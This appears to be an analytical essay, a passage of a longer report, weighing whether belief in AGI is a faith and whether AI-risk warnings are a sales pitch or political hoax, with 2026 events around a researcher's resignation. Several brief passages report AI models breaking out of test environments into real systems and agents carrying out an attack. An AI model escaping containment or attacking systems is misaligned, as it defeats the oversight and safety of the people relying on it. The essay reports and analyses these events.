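| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast for people to follow | Makes AGI the route to utopia |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and redesign the universe | Extends the ambition to whole galaxies |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better | Spread Yudkowsky's ideas about AI |
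| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning show how to do the most good | Brought money and recruits |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously | Makes safe AGI a moral priority |

The best-supported part of the thesis is that these movements share people and money. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement before Bostrom became a leading longtermist and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong. Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy programmer, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later called for a pause. According to *P(doom)*, an article by Mathur (2026) in a London student newspaper, he also has a stake in Anthropic. Torres compares the movements to neighbouring towns that have merged until nobody can find the borders. Landau-Taylor, who is no ally of Torres, described many of the same connections.

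In their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres also trace the drive for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They make this link through transhumanism, which the biologist Julian Huxley promoted under that name in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres classes modern transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", meaning that individuals rather than the state choose the enhancements.

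Torres adds evidence that old attitudes have survived. Bostrom once claimed in an email to the Extropians' mailing list that black people are less intelligent than white people. His later list of risks to humanity's future included the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children. A former effective altruist told Vox that leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

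This is a good reason to ask whose interests such people have in mind when they plan humanity's future, but it is a weaker explanation of where the goal of AGI came from. Good had described runaway machine intelligence in print more than twenty years before the Extropians organised, and someone could get the idea from him without drawing on Huxley. Becker also sees eugenics behind the ideology, but his history of the Singularity, the supposed moment of runaway change, goes from Good and the mathematician John von Neumann to the novelist Vernor Vinge.

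Gebru and Torres also claim that the bundle explains why companies are trying to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents this as the question behind their work. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but considers the ideology just as important. That view is plausible for the early years, when AGI had no customers and OpenAI was a nonprofit, but the ideology explains less about the spending of companies that now sell AI to enormous numbers of people.

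Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that AGI projects hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that the people building them use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything. A reader could reject all their historical claims about eugenics and still think that narrow systems are safer.

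### Salvation, conspiracy and cult

Becker, who has a doctorate in cosmology, reaches a similar conclusion but concentrates on whether the promised future is physically and politically possible. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell's (2025) review of the book, quotes Becker's summary of what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation": align the AI, avoid the apocalypse, and let technology deal with everything else.

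Becker's clearest case is Ray Kurzweil, who wants to bring back his dead father. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, bills and other papers, and expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and memories from living brains to make a program that talks as his father did. He believes that technology as a whole improves exponentially, and supports this with a chart of milestones that come closer together over time. Becker points out that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. People also remember recent inventions in finer detail than ancient ones, so almost any list of milestones will seem to speed up towards the time it was written.

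Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that technology billionaires have found "almost a religious faith" that makes their business interests match humanity's. He says this faith also gives them moral absolution and a sense that legal, biological and physical limits do not apply to them. He extends the charge beyond enthusiasts, and has spoken of a safety cult on another podcast.

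In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that people who believe in AGI resemble conspiracy theorists because they keep believing when predicted dates pass, think they see a truth that outsiders have missed, and hope for rescue from the world's troubles. The point about dates fairly describes much of the field's history. But a conspiracy theory normally accuses somebody of a hidden plot, whereas AI companies announce their plans to investors and the press. The comparison also doesn't show whether the latest predicted dates are better founded than the old ones.

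Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, made the most political version of the charge on 17 September, five days after Amodei called for slower development. Maréchal's "cult of AI" consists mainly of billionaires who expect to upload their minds and merge with AGI, and who will go to extraordinary lengths to do so. The essay describes their goal as a world where people are superfluous, and treats the cult and the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic movement, as the two parts of "technofascism". Maréchal admits dismissing all this as too absurd to argue with until 2025, when "the kooks" gained power.

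The essay is persuasive largely because of Elon Musk, who does combine enormous political influence with talk of preserving "the light of consciousness". But Maréchal also says these beliefs underlie the claim that AI is the most transformative technology of all time and will radically change work and politics. Economists, trade unionists and generals can believe something close to that without wanting to upload their minds. By treating an ordinary forecast as part of the creed, Maréchal makes it easy for readers to reject the forecast along with mind uploading.

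### What the enthusiasts say for themselves

Effective accelerationists, who shorten their name to e/acc, want AI developed as fast as possible. The name is a play on effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to May 2022, when a Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, also by Torres, sets out his reasoning roughly as follows:

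1. The universe is moving towards maximum disorder.
2. Life arose because it speeds this up by turning usable energy into unusable energy.
3. Intelligence does so faster than simple life, and companies and markets do so faster still.
4. People should therefore build AGI, spread through space and use as much energy as they can, because this is the "will of the universe".

Torres objects that the second step is a speculative theory, which Verdon borrowed from the physicist Jeremy England and presents as settled. The fourth step is worse, because even if the universe does tend towards disorder, it does not follow that anyone ought to help it do so.

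The idea that humans have a duty to serve a cosmic purpose is closer to religion than most of what safety researchers write. Some enthusiasts also make strong moral claims. Marc Andreessen has written that delaying AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, and that these are "a form of murder". He also put the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time. Verdon gives human extinction by AGI a "zero or near zero probability". He is at least as confident as Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of the opposite.

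Torres calls the argument between effective altruism and e/acc a family dispute. On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put the two an inch apart and the study of AI's present harms about three feet away. Verdon partly agreed, saying the two movements "align on quite a few things". Both want a large civilisation that spreads beyond Earth, and leading members of both would accept that its inhabitants might be machines, provided they are conscious.

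But Verdon does not speak for everyone who wants to build AI quickly. Mathur notes that President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have also called for rapid growth in AI. Trump cites competition with China, and a chipmaker has an obvious commercial motive, neither of which depends on the second law of thermodynamics.

### Shared assumptions and opposite demands

The most useful reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, which accepts that the label is partly right. It compares the bundle to liberal democracy. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, both think citizens should choose their leaders and may criticise them. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to decide it,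 and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Newcomers to the debate are unlikely to know that these assumptions are controversial, and the word TESCREAL can help them see that.

Brennan complains that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a debate from the assumptions behind it. An effective altruist may accept the argument about AI danger without wanting to become posthuman. Many people who build AI have never heard of the seven ideologies. Gebru and Torres's position is more careful than some of the popular versions. Globaia, in a simplified guide to their paper, says that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views. But Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven, a very low bar for membership of a movement that the same article calls a "religion" for atheists.

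It is unclear how common the full set of beliefs is. Torres defends the acronym in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* by imagining a guest at a Silicon Valley party who expects AI to design its own successors, bring utopia to Earth and then colonise the universe at nearly the speed of light. A commenter on the copy posted on LessWrong guessed that fewer than 20 percent of technology company employees are transhumanists.

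The sociologist James Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh discussed their left-wing objections to the label on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). They think it resembles a conspiracy theory in which a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promotes a single toxic creed, and they want left-wing politics to have a hopeful vision of technology. The charge of conspiracy thinking goes too far, because the overlaps are public, several of the labels plainly fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and grouping people in an unflattering way doesn't accuse them of a plot.

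Almost anyone can also be criticized for the ancestry of their ideas. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarianism echoes theological writing from the early and middle twentieth century. If that history doesn't discredit their criticism, Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society can't by itself discredit a worry about AI.

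Torres's moral objection to the bundle is largely about longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives. Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that he is right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10^-20) would save 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives on average. That is far more than the eight billion people alive today, and Torres fears that believers could justify sacrificing almost any number of them.

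Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat such results as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who work on AI risk generally expect powerful AI well before 2100. They do not think they are working on a one-in-a-billion chance. If the chance of extinction is as high as 1 percent, the expected number of deaths among people already alive is 80 million, which matters even without counting future people. Torres has a stronger point in asking what a person who did accept the larger sum, with future people included, would be willing to do.

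The thesis is hardest to apply to people who want AI development stopped. Torres says that accelerationists and doomers belong to the same movement. Yudkowsky's institute did begin with the aim of speeding up AI, and he still hopes that people will one day reach the stars. Rob Bensinger, who works there, has joked that "doomer" is the name for an accelerationist who makes exceptions for AI and a few other dangerous technologies. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, has described himself in much the same way.

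The two groups do hope for similar things, but they want governments to do opposite things now. A worldwide ban on large training runs would close the laboratories that e/acc wants to expand. On 16 September 2026, according to Mathur, an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump and wrote in the caption that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Ben Goertzel, cosmism's best-known advocate, who wrote *The Cosmist Manifesto*, has also taken sides. He accused effective altruists of manipulating the media over Jacob Coxon's resignation.

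Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. If calling for a halt served the project of building AGI, Torres would be serving it too. Torres could answer that motives matter, and that Yudkowsky wants a pause only until someone can build a safe, godlike AI. But that answer would not apply to Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon or the many members of the public who back a halt because they fear for their jobs or their children, since they have no link to the seven ideologies.

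A narrower version of the claim holds up better. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the people loudest about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The early funding of DeepMind and OpenAI supports this. The claim is about effects, so it can be true even if later members of the movement sincerely want to stop what its founders helped create.

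### Whether belief in AGI is still faith

Calling a belief faith means that people hold it without enough evidence, or would hold it whatever the evidence. The record of dated predictions gives some support to that charge. Most of the entries below come from Becker's chapter, and the last is his own forecast from his interview with Hendrix.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
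|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | A computer able to design a better one, probably by 1978 | Wrong by decades |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer beats a human at chess by 2000 | Right: it happened in 1997 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years | Did not happen by 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2009 | Technology able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, repeatedly | AI able to do everything a human can by 2029 | Open |
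| Becker, 2025 | No AGI in any meaningful sense within four years | Open |

Becker was sure of his prediction and said "there's no science to support the claims about AI". Farrell wrote in June 2025 that most members of the main professional association for AI did not expect current methods to produce self-improving AGI any time soon, and he agreed with them. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* repeated Becker's warning that models trained on text written by other models might collapse into nonsense.

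Models have improved instead, and by late 2026 AI agents could often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In 1951 Good guessed that machines would overtake humans intellectually at about the point when they could do their own programming. AI has not fully reached that point, but it does a growing share of the work of building its successors.

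This evidence does not show that AGI is about to arrive. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so AI companies can train systems to write these more easily than to manage a hospital or judge a witness. Today's systems also make mistakes that a competent employee would not. People who expect AGI within a few years may be wrong, but "faith" is no longer an accurate word for their forecast, because they can now point to measured results and can say what would change their minds, such as several years without further gains.

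Critics have a better complaint about the term AGI. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* contrasts several definitions that leading companies use. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a test of $100 billion in profit, and Mark Zuckerberg said he had no one-sentence definition. With so many definitions available, a company can declare success whenever it likes, as Becker expects companies to do. The core argument still holds, because it depends on what a system can do, not on when somebody announces AGI.

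Some believers probably did start from something like faith, before there was much to measure. Farrell compares them to the Calvinists in Max Weber's account of capitalism, whose fear of damnation drove them to work and save, building up the capital that the modern economy needed. He suggests that the dream of eternal life may likewise have led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative. If so, a belief that went beyond the available evidence helped to produce later evidence. Just Tech is too quick to dismiss the warnings when it concludes, from their resemblance to older prophecies, that they are of little concern for policy.

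The word still suits the larger promises. Nothing AI has achieved shows that it can bring back Kurzweil's father or let anyone live for 500 years. Growth also can't go on forever. Becker notes that energy use has been rising by about 3 percent a year. At that rate it multiplies by 10,000 in a little over 300 years, and Toby Ord estimates that 10,000 times current use is roughly the planet's full capacity. Spreading into space would only delay the end of growth.

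Becker is also persuasive about climate change, which Sam Altman has proposed to tackle by building a superintelligence and asking it for help. Most of the necessary technology already exists, and the main obstacle is getting people and governments to use it. Becker thinks a superintelligence could make them use it only by taking over the world, which is the danger described in the core argument.

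## The claim that the warnings are a sales pitch, a power grab or a hoax

Critics who call the fear of AI a faith usually accept that the people who voice it are sincere. Other critics question their motives. Some accuse AI companies of frightening the public to sell products or win rules that suit them, and in September 2026 President Trump dismissed the whole subject as a hoax. These accusations are aimed at different people and need different evidence.

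### Four claims about motive

Fear might work as advertising, because a customer who hears that an AI could wipe out humanity may conclude that it could also run an office. Quartz interpreted an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". The essay uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, and the phrase describes a product that would appeal to customers.

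Fear of AI might also help AI companies win favourable regulation. Regulatory capture means shaping regulation so that it serves the firms it should restrain, and safety rules can favour large firms because fixed costs are a bigger burden for small ones. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that testing and paperwork cost every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that takes in $50 million. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to regulatory capture.

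A third possibility is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI companies already cause. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) complains that science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and don't lead to realistic changes in policy. Butterick is a lawyer who brings copyright cases against AI companies, so he has an interest in which harms get attention. But he thinks the danger is real. He accepts that AI systems can break out of their containers, and he wrote in 2024 that an alignment failure was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malevolent machine was.

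Trump's accusation is the most serious, because a hoax requires somebody to spread a story they know is false. A company could gain from advertising, regulation or distraction even if everyone there were sincere.

The table sets out what each claim would lead one to expect, with sincere belief added for comparison.

| Claim | Who should be warning | When | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | People with AI products or shares to sell | Around product launches and share sales | None, and they should stop if investors take fright |
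| Favourable regulation | Leaders of the biggest companies | When they are ahead, or when stricter rules look likely | Less than the rules would cost their rivals |
| Distraction | Companies facing complaints about present harms | When that pressure rises | None, since rules about remote dangers leave today's business alone |
| Political hoax | Organised opponents of the government | Before elections | Little, and they should gain votes or donations |
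| Sincere belief | People inside and outside companies, whether or not they own shares | From early on, and more often as AI improves | Sometimes a lot |

People can have several motives at once, so a single fact rarely rules out any of these claims. A fact is evidence for one of them only if it would be more likely under that claim than under sincere belief.

### From a resignation to the "hoax" posts

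Alarm was growing before anyone resigned. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, according to an Associated Press story on MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

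On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that his argument was narrower than most summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the commercial pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

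Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These statements make a poor advertisement. A company might want customers to think its product is powerful, but it would hardly want the person in charge of controlling that product to say publicly that the company has no plan for doing so.

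On 12 September, the heads of four rival AI companies publicly agreed with one another within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

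Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step.

The timing partly supports the claim about favourable regulation. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The threat of a crackdown helps explain why four competitors spoke up on the same day, but not why Amodei had asked for regulation earlier, such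 as in his Senate testimony in July 2023.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, responded late that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else "an election-season psyop", meaning psychological manipulation. This is a bad test, because a company that sincerely feared AI would also refuse if it expected less careful rivals to overtake it. Coxon had described that dilemma four days earlier.

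Sacks is not a neutral observer either. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes how Sacks, an investor and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, directed White House AI policy during the first year of Trump's term and now co-chairs the president's science council. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider checking the most advanced models before release. Trump then weakened a plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders warned that it could slow American companies while China raced ahead. So within about three months, some industry leaders argued against a safety rule and others asked for new ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single corporate plan.

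On 11 September, the hosts of *All-In* had already spent much of an episode presenting the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. According to Basu, they linked it to the election and to the growing threat that open-source AI, which anyone can download and use, poses to the big companies. Sacks calls the supposed organisers the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a term that covers well-funded safety groups and some former Biden administration officials.

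Trump adopted the theory within days. In Ireland that weekend, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. On Monday 14 September he published a series of posts that listed fear of AI as a hoax, along with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. The same day he called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at an *All-In* conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, backed him.

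*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes posts in which Trump comes closest to an argument when he asks why business leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them. This conflicts with the charge of regulatory capture made by his own adviser, Sacks, who meant that the leading AI companies want the rules in order to get richer. They can't be seeking rules for that reason if those rules would ruin them. Trump and Sacks can both be right only if the companies expect the government to enforce the rules weakly.

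By 15 September, a Department of War account on X had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, went on Fox News and blamed calls for AI safety on an entrenched ideology that he found "pretty dystopian". Scribner dates both remarks to the days after the companies called for a slowdown.

Nolan and Forlini also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, without giving a date, accusing effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and of trying to force the military into submission. His words fit an earlier dispute better. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Readers who see the three quotations together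 could mistake a dispute about military contracts for a response to warnings about extinction.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 16 September that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon could have been sincere even if someone had helped him with the publicity. A day later, Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was using memes to portray effective altruists as the enemy.

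The most elaborate version of the attack was a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that one of Trump's political advisers, from outside the White House, wrote it to portray EA as a fringe, cultish movement. The adviser claimed that EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Amodei as one of the people who built its network.

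The memo has some basis in fact, because the Amodeis have a family tie to Open Philanthropy, but neither sibling identifies with the movement. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting any of them to Amodei. A conservative reader could come to strongly dislike Amodei from the memo without learning why he thinks AI is dangerous.

Hostility to EA extends beyond Trump's side. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company. The donor called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous" and dismissed its claims about AI safety.

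### Who pays for each side

Sacks is right that AI safety has rich backers. Groups linked to effective altruism have paid for alignment research for years, and safety charities also pay video creators. But the best-known grant, Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, helped one of the leading companies grow, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a campaign against the industry.

Opponents of tougher AI rules also have plenty of money. Sacks has endorsed a midterm election operation with more than $100 million to spend on advancing Trump's AI agenda and punishing candidates who want tougher rules. Other groups include Leading the Future, which the industry supports, and Build American AI, a "dark-money" group that does not have to name its donors.

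*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by Model Republic on 25 September, is the fullest attempt to trace the backlash. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, the research group that Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator. All nine had existed for a long time, and all became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

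Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. Some belonged to people connected with *All-In* or with Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, which funds some of those groups. He concluded that the charge of running a paid influence campaign applies as much to the accusers as to those they accuse.

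The Midas Project, the nonprofit that publishes Model Republic, takes a side in this dispute. Johnston founded it, and it campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He acknowledges some of the evidence against his conclusion. He grants that powerful safety groups deserve scepticism, and he names prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think the warnings are industry hype.

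His data show who joined in, but he found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so the data can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. They also can't show that anyone coordinated the attacks, because independent critics would post at the same time too after a resignation that tens of millions of people had read about. Proving coordination would require evidence of shared instructions or payments, or at least identical wording that the critics could not have copied from one another.

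Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic on 16 November, later provided better evidence of payment. Dowdell reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote a series of articles over more than a year. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Dowdell thinks a marketing company called Urban Legend organised the campaigns. Most posts did not mention a sponsor, but one was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

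The word "probably" is needed because a single disclosed advertisement is good evidence about that post but weaker evidence about the others. The campaigns began long before September 2026, so they were not just a response to Coxon. An influencer who takes money may also agree with the message, and the same is true of people who make videos for safety groups.

Dowdell's report makes an industry-wide plot to frighten the public look less likely. He connects Build American AI to Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's colleague Sam Altman had publicly supported slowing down. OpenAI's leaders may disagree, or the company may be trying to keep both sides happy.

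### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

In October 2026 Alexander wrote that the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". Alexander argued that people without ties to AI companies are just as worried as people with them, that the leaders who now warn about AI did so before they had companies, and that the warnings would be a very stupid plot.

Amodei is his main example of someone who warned about AI early. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed how to deal with the danger from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose published record runs to 62 pages. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not yet work in technology. By his own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research.

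Amodei has also long been interested in getting AI companies to cooperate. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped the organisations building AI could work together on safety as their number grew. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI companies might prevent a dangerous race and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. Amodei's three-step plan of 2026 looks a lot like Hedley's proposal.

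This is strong evidence against the hoax claim, since an election in 2026 can't explain an argument from 2013. It is also strong evidence against the idea that company leaders invented the danger to advertise their products, but weaker evidence about why they talk about it now. Someone can hold a belief for honest reasons and later find that it is good for business, which may then affect how often and how loudly they repeat it.

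Several people have warned about AI at some financial cost to themselves. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

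Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still owns shares in OpenAI and could profit if frightening talk raised the value of AI companies generally. However, he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too, and someone motivated by money would be unlikely to leave Anthropic two months before his shares were due. He may have gained fame and influence, which are harder to measure. He also told Mills that he feared Anthropic would compromise on safety to outlast its competitors but had not seen it do so, which someone trying to do the company as much damage as possible would probably have left out.

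Outsiders are at least as important to Alexander's case. He cites a large survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, which is slightly wrong because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak more freely. But Hinton had less to gain from hype after he left. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Hinton and Bengio, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If spreading fear helped sell AI, LeCun would have more reason to do it than the other two.

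Other sellers of AI also seem to think fear is bad for business. Curi and Caputo reported that Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were trying to promote a more positive message in response to public hostility. Anthropic's warnings have also made it a government target just before it tries to sell shares to the public, which worries investors. When some of its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it, and one later explained that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

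That supports Alexander's third argument, that a plot would be stupid, but hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a plan can be sensible when it is made and still fail. A reputation for caution may have helped Anthropic attract customers and staff for years before it became a political burden. The harm to the company in 2026 therefore shows that the warnings were risky for it, but not that nobody there ever expected to benefit from them.

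The distraction claim is also weak as an account of what companies intend. In his September essay, Amodei discusses cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as well as extinction, and he relies heavily on an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out that July. He would have had little reason to do so if he wanted people to forget about the damage AI is already doing. Talk of extinction might still draw attention away from other subjects without anyone intending it, and researchers have tested that with experiments.

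### Sincere, and still good for business

Alexander's evidence shows that most of the people giving the warnings believe them. The best reply, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), accepts this but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", however honest he is. For example, Karpf says Amodei is very worried about AI, but not worried enough to put off Anthropic's sale of shares. In his longer article, Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down, and has been telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

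The market can produce this result without any dishonesty. Building the most advanced AI requires enormous amounts of money and computing power, and the people who supply them expect a return. A company that gave up too much growth for the sake of safety would lose their support and fall behind. The companies that stay ahead will therefore tend to be those whose caution has not slowed their growth much, and their leaders can sincerely believe that what is good for safety is also good for the company.

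Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share sale appears to pass Karpf's test. But companies delay share sales for many reasons, and it would be naive to trust the stated reason only when it sounds noble.

One line in Amodei's essay supports Karpf's argument. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leading company keeps its lead. But companies are also unlikely to accept limits that would let their rivals overtake them, so Amodei could have written the line for practical reasons as easily as for selfish ones.

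Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are usually suspect under competition law, because customers tend to lose. An exception might be as sensible as letting airlines share information about crashes if advanced AI could escape human control, but it would protect a cartel if it couldn't. So nobody can tell from Amodei's motives alone whether an exception would be justified.

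Critics with different politics worry about who would control the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI more secretive and put it in fewer hands. Petti's claim is about effects, so proof that those who are afraid mean well would not refute it.

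Another complaint is that the plan asks for too little. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Karpf objected to Amodei comparing outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

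In November Amodei published a second plan that partly addressed these objections. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside tests, with evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's new plan did not win over his opponents. Sacks again called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 1 December, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in the conservative *National Review*, said the proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Two days later, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who stood to benefit most from the rules.

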